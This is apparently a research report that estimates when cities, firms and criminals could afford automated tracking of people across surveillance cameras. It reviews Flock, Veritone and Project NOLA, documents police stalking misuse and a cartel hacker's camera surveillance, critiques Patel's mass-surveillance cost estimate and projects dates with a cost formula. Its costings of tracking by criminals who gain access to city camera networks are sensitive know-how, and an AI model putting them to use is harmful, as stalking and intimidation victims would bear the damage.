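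| Cisco Meraki cross-camera tracking | people, by full-body appearance | the customer's own |
| Veritone Track | people and vehicles, by appearance | any video that investigators collect |
| Flock Safety | cars, by plate and look; people, by typed description | the customer's own, plus those that other customers share |
| Project NOLA | people, by face | cameras on private property in New Orleans |

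### Tracking inside one customer's buildings

Cisco, which makes network equipment, offers cross-camera tracking to customers who use its Meraki cameras. According to Cisco's *Cross-Camera Tracking* (2025), a guard selects a person in one recording and, with one click, gets clips of the same person from the other cameras. The software matches full-body features instead of faces. The guard can export the useful moments, such as when the person entered and left an area.

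The search covers only the customer's own cameras, which makes the job much easier. Suppose 2,000 people visit a shopping centre in a day and each passes ten cameras. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, a search of those 20,000 sightings returns 20 false matches, which a guard can reject in a minute or two. The same software would return 5,000 from the thousand street cameras in the earlier example. Visitors also seldom change clothes between cameras, and the owner can add a camera wherever the software keeps losing people.

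Analysing 40 cameras around the clock would cost the shopping centre $10,000 a year at the earlier estimate of $250 per camera per year, perhaps a sixth of what it pays one guard. Cisco provides the feature through the online portal where customers already view their video, so their extra cost is probably even lower.

### Police tracking without faces

Veritone, an American AI company, sells police a tool called Track. It matches people by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, but not by skin colour, according to The Marshall Project (2025), a news organisation that covers criminal justice. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, explained the tool's purpose in an MIT Technology Review article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, by asking how the company could help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". The Marshall Project describes Track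 as a way for police departments to skirt rules on face recognition, because it uses no data that most American laws count as biometric.

Police forces and universities use Veritone's Track, according to Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes*, and federal prosecutors began using it in criminal investigations in August 2024. BGR reports 400 customers for Veritone's AI products as a whole. News outlets often give that number for Track alone, which may have far fewer.

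Veritone's Track grew out of academic research on re-ID. Veritone built it on technology from a company it bought in 2022. A professor at Queen Mary University of London had founded that company in 2007 after long research on tracking people and vehicles in public places. Veritone extended Track to vehicles in 2024. The company said criminals often remove or change their license plates, according to StateScoop (2024), which covers technology in state government.

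Track runs in the cloud on video that investigators supply, so it isn't confined to one building. A detective could use it to follow someone from a station to a front door on the other side of the city. Track would make the matching cheaper, but she would first have to collect the recordings from every shop and landlord along the way. The software would also have to match footage from cameras it had never seen, which greatly lowers accuracy in the benchmarks.

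### Flock's subscription

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose main product is a roadside camera that reads number plates, has solved much of the footage problem for cars. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, Flock has put up more than 120,000 cameras in more than 6,000 communities since 2017, and they record 20 billion plate scans a month. The cameras run on solar panels and send their data over mobile networks. Customers lease them for around $3,000 each per year.

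a16z's *Flock and the Future of Safety in American Cities* explains how Flock got the price down. The article comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock, so its praise needs discounting, but the engineering account is plausible. Installing an older plate reader cost about $50,000, because crews had to dig trenches for power and fibre and the camera needed special infrared hardware. Spread over eight years, that is $6,250 a year before any running costs. Flock's founders built their first prototype in a weekend from an Android phone, a solar panel and a battery, for less than $1,000. They sold first to homeowners' associations, whose boards could approve $2,000 to $3,000 a year without a long procurement process.

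Public contracts fit a price of $3,000 per camera per year. In Sumner, a small city in Washington state, a $50,000 grant covered the first year of a Flock system, including installation, and the city now owes about $39,000 a year, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. That would pay for 13 cameras. EFF also reports that Denver's council voted down a $666,000 extension in May 2025. At the same price, that would have paid for 111 cameras for two years, and Denver had 110. Flock's revenue fits too. 120,000 cameras would bring in $360 million a year, and Flock said last year that its annual revenue had passed $300 million.

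Flock charges $3,000 a year per camera, about three and a half times the earlier estimate of $850 for a new city camera. That estimate excludes staff, however, and even one engineer would cost a town with 20 cameras $5,000 a year per camera. For a town of that size, $3,000 with no engineer is a good price.

The price also buys less than continuous tracking. The 120,000 cameras make 20 billion scans a month, or about 5,500 per camera per day. The United States has roughly 290 million registered vehicles, so the average vehicle is scanned about 70 times a month, a little over twice a day. Drivers in towns with many cameras are scanned far more often. In January 2026 a federal judge in Norfolk, Virginia, upheld that city's Flock network partly because the cameras took "discrete pictures at different locations", according to a16z. Two pictures a day leave most of a journey unrecorded, but over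 a month they are enough to show where someone works and which nights they spend away from home.

### Sharing removes the cost of the network

A Flock customer decides whether other agencies may search its cameras, and most of the network's value comes from this sharing. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, lists a case in which a Texas sheriff's deputy ran one search across 83,000 Flock cameras. A town with 20 cameras pays $60,000 a year. If it has the same access, that is 72 cents for each camera it can search. Leasing all 83,000 itself would cost about $250 million a year.

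Officers use this reach constantly. Utah's governor found that police had searched ten Flock cameras in one county more than five million times between February 2022 and July 2026, and that nearly 97% of the searches came from agencies outside Utah. Mises Wire's *The High Cost of the Automated Flock-Camera Surveillance State*, an opinion piece hostile to the cameras, quotes the figures, which work out to about 3,000 searches a day. Few officers in 45 other states can have had a particular interest in that county, so the searches probably covered the whole network at once, including these ten cameras.

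Private customers add cameras that the police don't pay for. Flock has more than 12,000 customers, of which about 7,000 are police agencies and the rest include shops, hotels and homeowners' associations. According to a16z, some businesses open their feeds to the police for 24 or 48 hours after an incident and others share nothing. Companies can also share watch lists. According to a Flock announcement quoted by the South Dakota branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, a firm can add a vehicle to a list, and every subscriber to that list gets an alert the next time a camera reads its plate. A retail chain could use this to follow a suspected shoplifter's car through cities where the chain has no shops.

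Flock also sells drones, which can cover the gaps between cameras. The Police Accountability Board of Berkeley, California (2026) warned the city about drones that automatically follow a vehicle in real time, with the tracking shown on the same screen as Flock's other tools. The board knew of no assessment of these abilities used together. a16z describes a drone in Colorado that followed an armed robbery suspect from 400 feet up until he parked in his own driveway. The best re-ID software can barely match people from about that height, but the drone didn't need to match him because it never lost sight of him.

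A pooled network loses value when members leave. The Institute for Justice's *ALPR Camera Contract Cancelations* (2026) lists 284 places that have ended contracts for plate readers, mostly over privacy. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* reports that more than 90 cities and counties ended Flock contracts in August 2026, and that the state governments of Texas and Florida restricted its use soon afterwards. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, had already dropped its partnership with Flock. Even 284 cancellations would be less than 5% of the communities Flock serves. But the effect on tracking depends on which members leave, because if one large city leaves, a driver can cross it without being recorded.

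### Project NOLA

Project NOLA, a local nonprofit, runs a city-wide camera network in New Orleans. It puts cameras on homes, businesses and churches whose owners agree to host them, and watches the feeds from its own control room. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that about 200 of these cameras had been matching passing faces against a list of wanted people since early 2023. When the software found a match, it sent an alert with the person's location to police officers' phones.

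Project NOLA's cameras tracked people on a watch list across a city, much like London's live face recognition, but without the counts of false alerts that London publishes. A city ordinance allowed police to use face recognition only in specific investigations of violent crime. The police chief suspended the automatic alerts in April 2025 while the department checked whether they complied with the ordinance. By Project NOLA's own count, the cameras had played a part in at least 34 arrests.

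Volunteers host Project NOLA's cameras, which extends its network much as sharing extends Flock's. The volunteers provide the wall, electricity and internet connection, whereas Hong Kong spent much of its budget on poles, permits and fibre. The New Orleans city council never had to vote on a budget for the network, so it had no routine occasion to debate it.

### Searches by description and by pattern

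Some of Flock's cameras record pedestrians, and its FreeForm tool lets officers search the pictures in ordinary language, though the company has long told the public that its plate readers don't recognise or track people. Police have used the tool at least hundreds of times to look for people, with searches such as "person on skateboard", according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once, and some named the target's race. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as one of Flock's own example searches.

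Because a description fits many people, such a search works well only when it covers a small area and a short time. In a16z's best example, the only description of an attempted murderer was that he wore white Converse shoes. An operator found him on a nearby camera and officers arrested him, all within 17 minutes. Searching a whole city for the same description would return hundreds of people.

Face recognition would attach a name to such a sighting. Kimery (2026), in *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data*, reports that another company, Vidizmo, offers to run face recognition on footage that police export from Flock. Buyers can assemble a full tracking system, including the anchors, from separate products, and each maker can say that its product does only part of the job.

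Flock's newest tool lets police search without starting from a suspect. WIRED revealed in August 2026 that the company was testing the tool, called OS Investigate. It has 69 prewritten prompts, according to Gizmodo's summary of the WIRED report, *Flock's New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. Of these, 14 need no plate, name or physical description, according to another summary, Constantin (2026), *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement*. An officer enters a place, a period and a behaviour, and the tool returns the vehicles or people that match. One prompt looks for possible witnesses by finding the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over two weeks. Another finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. The tool can then add the names, addresses, relatives and phone numbers linked to a plate.

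A pattern of movement is poor evidence against anyone. Suppose 100,000 vehicles use a district and ten of them belong to shoplifting gangs. If the shop prompt catches all ten but also fits 1% of the others, it returns about 1,010 vehicles, and 99% of the drivers are innocent. A Christmas shopper would fit it. An independent security researcher who goes by Buchodi and helped WIRED with the investigation made the same objection in Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*. Buchodi also said the tool might be quite useful to investigators.

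WIRED's reporters worked out what Flock's OS Investigate does from its interface code. They never used the tool and couldn't see what checks Flock applies on its own servers. Flock says the tool is separate from its plate readers, works on information that agencies can already access, and may change before release.

Police already stop people based on such patterns. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) describes an ACLU report on a Virginia woman who was stopped in 2025 while driving from Louisiana towards Florida. The officer first told her that she had stayed too long in the left lane, then that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". By her account, he showed her a map of the places where cameras had photographed her car. The ACLU objects that police used to search plate records for people they already suspected, while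 the newer tools flag people for them to suspect. Flock also offers a search for vehicles that often travel together, which the ACLU of South Dakota regards as a way to track whom people associate with.

### The vendors' evidence that it works

Flock says its cameras help police investigate a million crimes a year. That is one investigation for every 240,000 scans, which may still be a good return, since a scan costs about a seventh of a cent. The million includes any case in which Flock played a part, however small, and doesn't show how many the police would have solved without it.

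The a16z claim that Flock helps resolve about 20% of all reported crime where it operates is hard to accept as it stands. According to the same article, 86% of car thefts and nearly 70% of robberies go unsolved, so police solve about 14% and 30% of these crimes by any method. Flock would have to contribute to a very large share of the crimes American police solve, which is believable only if "helps resolve" includes any case in which an officer ran a search.

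Crime trends in particular cities are also weak evidence. San Francisco installed 400 plate readers in 2024 and added 80 drones, and major crimes fell 44% between 2023 and 2025. But crime was falling across the country in those years, and the city changed how it prosecuted crime at the same time. a16z also says that Oakland's crime rose when San Francisco adopted Flock because criminals moved across the city line. If so, part of San Francisco's fall came from crime moving to Oakland.

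Denver, by contrast, switched its readers off on 31 March 2026. Three weeks later the police chief said that homicides were 50% above the same point in 2025, with about six in the previous ten days. Denver had 37 homicides in all of 2025, or about 11 by late April if they were spread evenly, so a 50% rise meant around six extra deaths. An increase of that size can easily happen by chance. The chief said that losing the cameras had hampered investigations, but didn't blame it for the killings.

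Individual cases show more clearly what the cameras can do. After a series of shootings in Austin in 2026, police sent the description of a white Kia to neighbouring forces. A Flock camera belonging to Manor, a town twelve miles away, read the car's plate, and Manor's officers located the car 38 minutes after the alert. Austin had ended its own Flock contract the year before. One camera in the right place was enough to find a car on a watch list, as it was to find the journalist in Guiyang.

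Police have also stopped or arrested innocent people while using these cameras. In Brookfield, Wisconsin, officers with drawn guns stopped an innocent person after a Flock alert for a vehicle that should have been removed from the alert list, according to the Institute for Justice. In Auburn, Washington, police using the cameras to look for a shooting suspect arrested the wrong man.

### Officers who looked up their partners

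People with authorized access are best placed to misuse these systems. The Washington Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused or charged over misuse of plate readers, 46 of them in cases involving Flock. Investigators said that in 26 cases the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

A police chief in a small town in Georgia used Flock to search for the cars of his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times in 13 months, often between midnight and 4 a.m. He texted her about her trips to the shops and the doctor, sometimes within minutes. She checked her walls for hidden cameras and had mechanics search her car for a tracker three times. He finally told her he was using Flock. Police arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial. In Wisconsin, prosecutors have charged an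 officer who, according to an investigator's affidavit, used Flock to check whether his pregnant girlfriend had visited a clinic. He has pleaded not guilty.

Eva Galperin of EFF told the Post that an abuser doesn't need to watch all the time, because the victim only has to believe that he could be watching at any moment. A network that photographs her car twice a day is enough to make her believe it. A system too inaccurate to follow a whole population can still be used to ruin one person's life, especially when the person following her knows her plate, her home and her habits.

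Some officers also run searches on behalf of other people, so someone without access can use a national tracking network through a person they know who has it. The Institute for Justice says that the Texas deputy who searched 83,000 cameras did so at the request of an abusive man, to find his partner, who had allegedly had a medication abortion. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after asking a co-worker to look up people she knew.

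Flock announced changes a week after the Post's investigation, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). Officers must now give a case number for every search, and software reviews all searches for abnormal activity. Both features had been optional, and about a third of Flock's agencies used the automatic review. The default storage time fell from 30 days to seven, which cuts the stored record for the average car from about 70 sightings to 16. An agency can still keep data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body agrees.

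Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the changes but would prefer a law to a company's settings, and he wants evidence that the automatic review works before anyone relies on it. In some towns the police chief reviews the searches, and chiefs are among the accused. Requiring officers to give a reason for a search does little if nobody reads it. The Institute for Justice obtained two years of Norfolk's search records through a lawsuit and found that an officer had repeatedly typed "la la la la" as the reason.

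### Criminals who use other people's cameras

Organised criminals, like stalkers who are not police officers, first have to get access to a camera network that somebody else has built. Searching a few hours of video from 50 cameras would then cost them only about $4 in computing.

The best-documented case comes from a June 2025 audit by the US Justice Department's Inspector General of how well the FBI protects itself against surveillance. In 2018 someone connected to the Sinaloa drug cartel told the FBI that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official who worked there. He obtained the official's phone calls and location data, and used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people the official met. According to the FBI agent on the case, the cartel used this information to intimidate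 and sometimes kill potential informants and witnesses.

The cartel did this without any of the recent advances in matching people. The Inspector General's account mentions no re-ID software, and a person at a screen could have done the work, because a phone's location shows which camera to check next. In the terms used earlier, the phone was an anchor that never failed for long. The account is second-hand, based on what an informant told the FBI, and it doesn't give the number of deaths or how long the cartel had access. Still, it describes a case eight years ago in which criminals carried out watch-list following across a very large city and people died as a result.

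Automated matching would mainly let such a gang follow more people. In 2018 the hacker watched one official and the official's contacts. With software that suggests the next sighting, the same hacker could follow dozens of people or, if the network kept its recordings for a month, go back and trace everyone the official met in that time.

Gangs have also put up cameras of their own. In May 2015 the authorities in Tamaulipas, a Mexican state on the Texas border, took down 39 cameras that a criminal group had installed around the city of Reynosa. The cameras covered streets that soldiers and police used, so they served the same purpose as the lookouts Mexican gangs have long paid to report patrols. At the $2,000 per installed camera assumed earlier, all 39 would have cost $78,000, and a gang that needs no permits would pay much less. Such a network is affordable because it covers only a few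 dozen chosen places. It can be used to spot a convoy or see who enters a police station, but not to follow most people for more than a street or two.

People may not notice an extra camera. The Institute for Justice reports that officials in Millcreek, Utah, found a Flock camera on city property in 2026 and removed it because they couldn't work out who had installed it or who had access to its pictures. Nothing suggests that criminals were involved, but a city that can't account for a branded camera on its own land would probably miss a plain one on a private wall.

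In June 2025 the security company Bitsight counted more than 40,000 cameras around the world whose live video anyone could watch over the internet, about 14,000 of them in the United States. Many of the cameras show the inside of homes and offices, so a criminal could use one to learn when a house is empty. If the American cameras were spread evenly by population, a city of a million people would have about 40, which is too few to follow anyone across the city.

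An exposed camera matters more when it belongs to a tracking network. In December 2025, 404 Media reported that at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras, which can turn and zoom in on people automatically, had been open to the public. Its reporters stood in front of some of them and watched themselves live. Pooling makes tracking cheap for a small police force, but it also makes the network a better target, because one supplier's error can expose cameras in many cities at once. Pflugerville, Texas, switched off and covered its Flock cameras after a resident's records request showed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's data.

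### Why nobody knows how common this is

The Post found 46 Flock cases, which would mean that about one officer in 3,000 among Flock's 140,000 active users has faced an accusation. This is a minimum, and the true rate could be many times higher. The count depends heavily on how closely people look for misuse. About 50 of the 197 entries in the Institute for Justice's database, which later grew to more than 200, date from August 2026, when the Post published its investigation and many departments audited their searches. That cluster almost certainly reflects closer scrutiny rather than a sudden rise in misconduct.

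Several cases of misuse came to light without the log that Flock's system keeps of each search, although the company's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says the log exposed every documented case. The Georgia chief confessed by text message, a sheriff's office in Louisiana fired a deputy after a reporter asked about him, and in Massachusetts an investigation began when an officer's ex-girlfriend asked a court for protection. The logs were valuable for confirming what had happened, but they can't reveal an officer who gives a plausible reason and searches once a week.

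In Niceville, Florida, a former officer and his police chief disagreed about how widespread misuse was, and both had an interest in the answer. The officer, who lost his job after 192 improper searches, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" there misused the system. The chief replied that an audit had found only one person out of compliance.

There isn't even a minimum rate for criminals outside the police. A stalker's victim may eventually suspect something, because stalkers often want their victims to know, but cartels want to go unnoticed. The Mexico City case became public only because an informant talked and, seven years later, an auditor wrote about it. A camera owner who finds that strangers have been watching has little reason to say so, and may have no record of what they looked at.

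## Estimated dates for states, firms and criminals

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known public estimate of when a government could afford to watch everyone. In March 2026 the US Department of War was in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance. Patel responded with *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that some forms of mass surveillance are already legal and have been impractical only because no agency has enough people to watch every camera.

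### Patel's $30 billion

Patel assumes that the United States has 100 million cameras, that an AI model looks at one frame from each every ten seconds, that a frame takes 1,000 tokens, and that a good open model costs 10 cents per million tokens. One frame every ten seconds is 3.15 million frames a year, so each camera costs

3,153,600 × 1,000 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 = $315 a year

Watching all 100 million cameras would cost $31.5 billion, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. He expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would reduce the total to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. By 2030, he says, watching the whole country might cost the government less than remodelling the White House. Continuing his trend to March 2030 gives about $3 million, or three cents per camera.

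He also thinks that, with the safeguards removed, the best models of early 2027 may be able to do the work, and that open models will certainly be able to by 2028. A company's refusal to help would then no longer stop a government.

The number of cameras is plausible. *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (Stanley, 2019) cites an industry study that implies about 40 million American cameras in 2014. Biometric Update's *Surveillance cameras to reach 1 billion by 2021* reports a forecast by the research company IHS Markit that the total would rise from 70 million to 85 million by 2021. At that pace it would have passed 100 million in about 2023. But many of these cameras are inside shops, offices and homes, where few people pass them on the way across a city.

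The frame rate is a bigger problem. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 metres in the ten seconds between frames. A camera that sees 20 metres of pavement records them once or twice, and one that sees seven metres misses half the people who pass. Beihai's police also work from still pictures, but their cameras probably select pictures that show someone, while Patel's model gets whatever is in view when the frame is taken. His system would therefore take notes on who is around but could join few of those notes into routes.

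A tracker needs ten frames a second, and running the general model at that rate would cost $31,500 per camera per year at Patel's prices. Specialised software does the same job for about $250, including matching people between cameras. The $250 is close to Patel's $315 only by coincidence.

The token count and the price could each be far off. Google's current models use 70 tokens per video frame by default, which would cut Patel's figure to $22 per camera, though a model would describe people less well with so few tokens. At the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash, 1,000 tokens per frame would cost $2,365 per camera. Neither figure includes the cost of the text that the model writes.

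Patel also assumes that the government can get the video. Most of the cameras belong to private owners, and the cost of sending their footage to one place doesn't fall with the price of AI. If only a tenth of the cameras needed the $120-a-year network link from the earlier estimate, the links would cost $1.2 billion a year, almost 400 times what all the AI would cost in 2030 on Patel's trend.

The tenfold yearly fall matters most to his conclusion. The table applies other rates from the evidence on prices to his $31.5 billion.

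| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Cost in March 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Patel | $3 million |
| 52% | Zhu, adjusted for model quality | $1.7 billion |
| 33% | computing on AI chips, 2023–2025 | $6.3 billion |
| 10% | Zhu, same model | $21 billion |

Patel's rate of price decline matches how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen. Taking notes on a street scene is also a fixed task, so a buyer could switch to a smaller model each year until the models became too small to understand the scene. Even if the price fell by 52% a year, the cost in 2030 would be a minor item in the federal budget, so his claim that price won't protect Americans for long is sound. But the claim covers only taking notes on footage from cameras the government can access, which doesn't amount to following people.

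### Other published forecasts

No expert survey, prediction question or other published forecast appears to give a date by which a city, firm or criminal could afford to track people across cameras. Patel's forecast comes closest, but it concerns a different task.

Several writers predict cheap surveillance without naming a year. Stanley wrote in 2019 that analysing video would become as cheap as collecting it. By the estimates used here, this has now happened, since keeping an installed camera powered, connected and recording costs about $250 a year, and so does the computing needed to track people on it. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) predicts systems that can track everything people do in public "in the near future". Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that pervasive surveillance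 no longer depends on technical progress, only on policy and budgets.

Two older forecasts did name a year. Villasenor's 2011 estimate of the cost of storing Chongqing's video in 2020 was 20 to 40 times too low. He was right, though, that a government would need tools to search the recordings and might borrow them from commercial software. Clark (2020), in *COVID-19 Surveillance Strengthens Authoritarian Governments*, described a possible world of 2025 in which low-cost surveillance tools, sold mainly by authoritarian countries, had become the greatest threat to democracy. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, wrote it as a scenario for a forecasting project, so it should not be scored as a prediction. In the scenario, however, Americans notice relatively little overt surveillance, whereas by 2026 Flock alone had put up 120,000 cameras.

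Clark listed things to measure on the way to that world, including computer vision papers, money raised by surveillance companies and the tone of press coverage, but not the cost or accuracy of tracking. The forecasting questions that followed also left out cost and accuracy. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much new funding will facial recognition companies raise* (2020) drew 65 forecasters, and a question from RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) on the share of negative news articles about face recognition drew 130. The platform has since closed.

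Questions on the forecasting site Metaculus were similar. In one, from Metaculus (2019), forecasters gave a 3% chance that the ten cities with the most cameras per resident would all be in China a year later, and they were not. In another, Metaculus' *Will facial recognition be banned in at least 3 more U.S. cities*, they gave an 87% chance, and it happened. The closest question about the future, *More 1080p video feeds than humans*, asks whether high-definition video feeds will outnumber people in some year before 2040. It counts phones, cars and webcams as well as street cameras.

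The closest expert survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which ran in May and June. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of today's eight largest democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040. Some forecasters cited surveillance as a reason. The published highlights include no question about cameras.

### A formula for the date

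A buyer's yearly cost per camera has a part that stays about the same, F, and a part that falls as computing gets cheaper, V. Staff, licences, poles and network links belong to F. After t years the cost is

C(t) = F + V e^(−rt)

where r is the rate of decline. A price that falls 30% a year has r = 0.36. The buyer can afford tracking once the cost has fallen to their budget B. Setting C(t) equal to B and solving for t gives

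t = ln( V / (B − F) ) / r

If B is larger than F + V, the buyer can already afford the tracking. If B is no larger than F, the buyer will never be able to afford it, however cheap computing gets.

Take a city with 10,000 existing cameras where wages are a quarter of those in the main estimate. To follow 100 people live it would pay about $100 per camera for staff and $100 for licences, so F is $200. V is $250. Suppose that it can spend $250 per camera, or $2.5 million a year, which is about what five police districts would pay if each spent as much on upkeep as Huangpu's. Then

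t = ln(250 / 50) / 0.36 = 4.5 years

which is the middle of 2031.

The estimates below use three cases for computing.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per camera-year today | $120 | $250 | $850 |
| Yearly fall in its price | 50% | 30% | 10% |

In the early case, the city rents processors on contract and tracks at five frames a second. In the late case, it pays for a detector that can pick out distant people. Judging by tests on past technologies, a yearly fall of 50% is about the fastest plausible over five years. A yearly fall of 10% is close to the recent fall in the price of the H100.

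Budgets are harder to estimate, because nobody publishes the most they would pay. The rich city in the table can spend $1,350 per camera-year, as Hong Kong does for each added camera. The shopping centre can spend as much on its 40 cameras as one guard costs, and the small shop can spend $500 a year on four cameras. The retail chain wants to cover streets with 1,000 cameras of its own for $500,000 a year. The stalker has $500 a year and wants cameras at ten places his victim visits.

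### The dates

"Reached" means the buyer can already pay for the system, and "never" means cheaper computing alone won't make it affordable. Budgets and fixed costs are per camera per year.

| Buyer and use | Budget | Fixed cost | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rich city** | | | | | |
| Search of stored video | $1,350 | $230 | reached | reached | reached |
| Unchecked tracks of everyone | $1,350 | $280 | reached | reached | reached |
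| Following 100 people live | $1,350 | $510 | reached | reached | 2027 |
| The same with new cameras | $1,350 | $1,010 | reached | reached | 2035 |
| Corrected tracks of everyone, 99% accuracy | $1,350 | $5,570 | never | never | never |
| **Poorer city** | | | | | |
| Search of stored video | $250 | $130 | reached | reached | reached |
| Sightings of everyone, from still pictures | $250 | $145 | reached | reached | reached |
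| Unchecked tracks of everyone | $250 | $145 | 2027 | 2029 | 2046 |
| Following 100 people live | $250 | $200 | 2028 | 2031 | 2053 |
| The same with new cameras | $250 | $700 | never | never | never |
| **Firms** | | | | | |
| Shopping centre, following visitors live | $1,500 | $100 | reached | reached | reached |
| Small shop, following visitors live | $125 | $100 | 2029 | 2033 | 2060 |
| Retail chain, following people on city streets | $500 | $700 | never | never | never |
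| **Criminals** | | | | | |
| Officer misusing a plate network | – | – | reached | reached | reached |
| Gang with access to a city's cameras | – | – | reached | reached | reached |
| Stalker with ten cameras of his own | $50 | $245 | never | never | never |

The early and late dates each combine two extreme assumptions. For a buyer with exactly the budget shown, the actual date should fall between those two dates roughly nine times in ten. The budgets are guesses, and the range doesn't cover errors in them.

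Rich cities have been able to afford most of this for some time, and purchases by the richest Chinese districts fit that. Verdict's *AI enhanced public surveillance* cites an estimate that the face cameras in Xuhui, a Shanghai district of about 1.1 million people, could analyse 25.9 million faces a day, or more than twenty per resident.

For the poorer city, the date depends heavily on the method. Tracking everyone continuously becomes affordable in 2029 in the middle case, but recording sightings from still pictures, as in Beihai, is affordable now. Such a city can therefore already keep a rough file on each resident, which a forecast based only on continuous tracking would miss.

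The small shop's date is late because licences take most of its budget. Shops may get tracking before 2033, even if computing gets no cheaper, because suppliers can include it with a camera subscription, as Cisco does. Some small customers, such as the homeowners' associations that lease Flock cameras, also pay far more than $125.

For criminals, the price of computing hardly matters. A gang that has broken into a city's network could run 50 cameras live for about $34 a day, or $116 in the late case, and the Sinaloa cartel's hacker did the tracking by eye in 2018. An officer who misuses a police system pays nothing. In another such case, described in The Money Trails' *If Cameras Are Everywhere, Why Is America Dangerous?*, a Kansas police chief searched for his ex-girlfriend's car 228 times in four months. A stalker without access to such systems would need $2,450 a year for ten home-made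 cameras and their mobile connections, and cheaper computing would not reduce that cost. He can hide a location tracker in a car for far less, so he has little reason to wait for cheaper camera tracking.

For Patel's whole-country case, the formula gives a much later date than his. Tracking people on 100 million cameras with specialised software costs $25 billion a year today. If the $1.2 billion for network links stays fixed, the annual cost falls to $3 billion in spring 2034 in the middle case, compared with March 2027 on Patel's trend.

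### Which input moves the dates most

In the middle case, the estimated date for the poorer city that wants to follow 100 people is mid-2031. The table shows how that date shifts when one input changes at a time.

| Change | New date |
|---|---|
| Computing costs $120 today instead of $250 | mid-2029 |
| Computing costs $850 today | late 2034 |
| Computing gets 50% cheaper a year instead of 30% | spring 2029 |
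| Computing gets 10% cheaper a year | 2042 |
| The city can spend $300 per camera instead of $250 | mid-2029 |
| The city can spend $200 per camera | never |
| The city pays nothing for licences | spring 2028 |
| Staff cost 50% more | never |

The date depends most on the gap between the budget and the fixed cost. Cutting the budget by a fifth moves the date from 2031 to never, because the city then has no money for computing after paying its staff and suppliers. Doubling the present cost of computing delays the date by less than two years, because a price that falls 30% a year halves in about that time.

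The next factor is how quickly AI gets cheaper, which matters only for buyers whose budget is slightly above their fixed cost. Even the slowest decline changes little for a rich city, and even the fastest changes nothing for the retail chain.

A city may get automated tracking earlier than its own budget would allow, because others can pay part of the bill. *“Free” Surveillance Tech Still Comes at a High and Dangerous Cost* (Lipton and Hamid, 2026) reports that companies, federal agencies and wealthy donors have long given American police forces free surveillance equipment, which also bypasses local oversight. A donor who covered the poorer city's licences would bring its date forward by three years, and one who paid for its computing would bring it forward to today.

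The formula's weakest assumption is that staff costs stay fixed. Control-room operators account for $310 of the $510 fixed cost (F) in the rich city. If software did half their work, F would fall to $355, and the estimated date for a city with rich-country wages and only $500 to spend per camera would move from never to mid-2028. If software did all of it, the same city could start today. Operators spend much of their time finding lost targets and rejecting wrong matches. A general model that can judge pictures and call up the next camera might well take over part of this, though nobody seems to have published a test in a working control room.

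Rising wages can also delay the date. If staff in the poorer city became 3% more expensive each year after inflation, its estimated date would move from mid-2031 to late 2032. At 5%, the city would never reach that point unless its budget also grew, which it probably would if the city were getting richer that fast.

### Accuracy, access and law

The dates so far are for when a buyer can afford tracking. The buyer also needs software that is accurate enough, video to run it on, and either permission or a willingness to act without it. A buyer can't use tracking until all four conditions are met.

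In rich cities, accuracy is more likely than price to delay tracking. Following 100 people by their clothes across ordinary street cameras needs about 99% success per handoff between cameras. That is roughly the final target of IARPA's Video LINCS programme, which can't end before August 2028. The end of 2028 is therefore a reasonable earliest date for this kind of tracking, though the programme could miss its target. Cities with face cameras on most corners can start sooner, because frequent face matches let the system find people it has lost. In the poorer city, accuracy will probably also hold up tracking longer than price, but only by a few years, so delays in either could matter equally.

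Tracking everyone correctly requires a success rate above 99.9%, which no public programme has set as a target. The rich city could afford to repair the faulty tracks at that accuracy, but not at 99%. There is no sound way to estimate when this level of use will arrive, because the benchmark trends don't support a forecast.

The formula also leaves out the consequences of mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect on video was not pregnant. A government that has to compensate people, or that loses public support, may stop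 using a system it can easily afford. A government that answers to nobody won't take these consequences into account, so its estimated dates are earlier.

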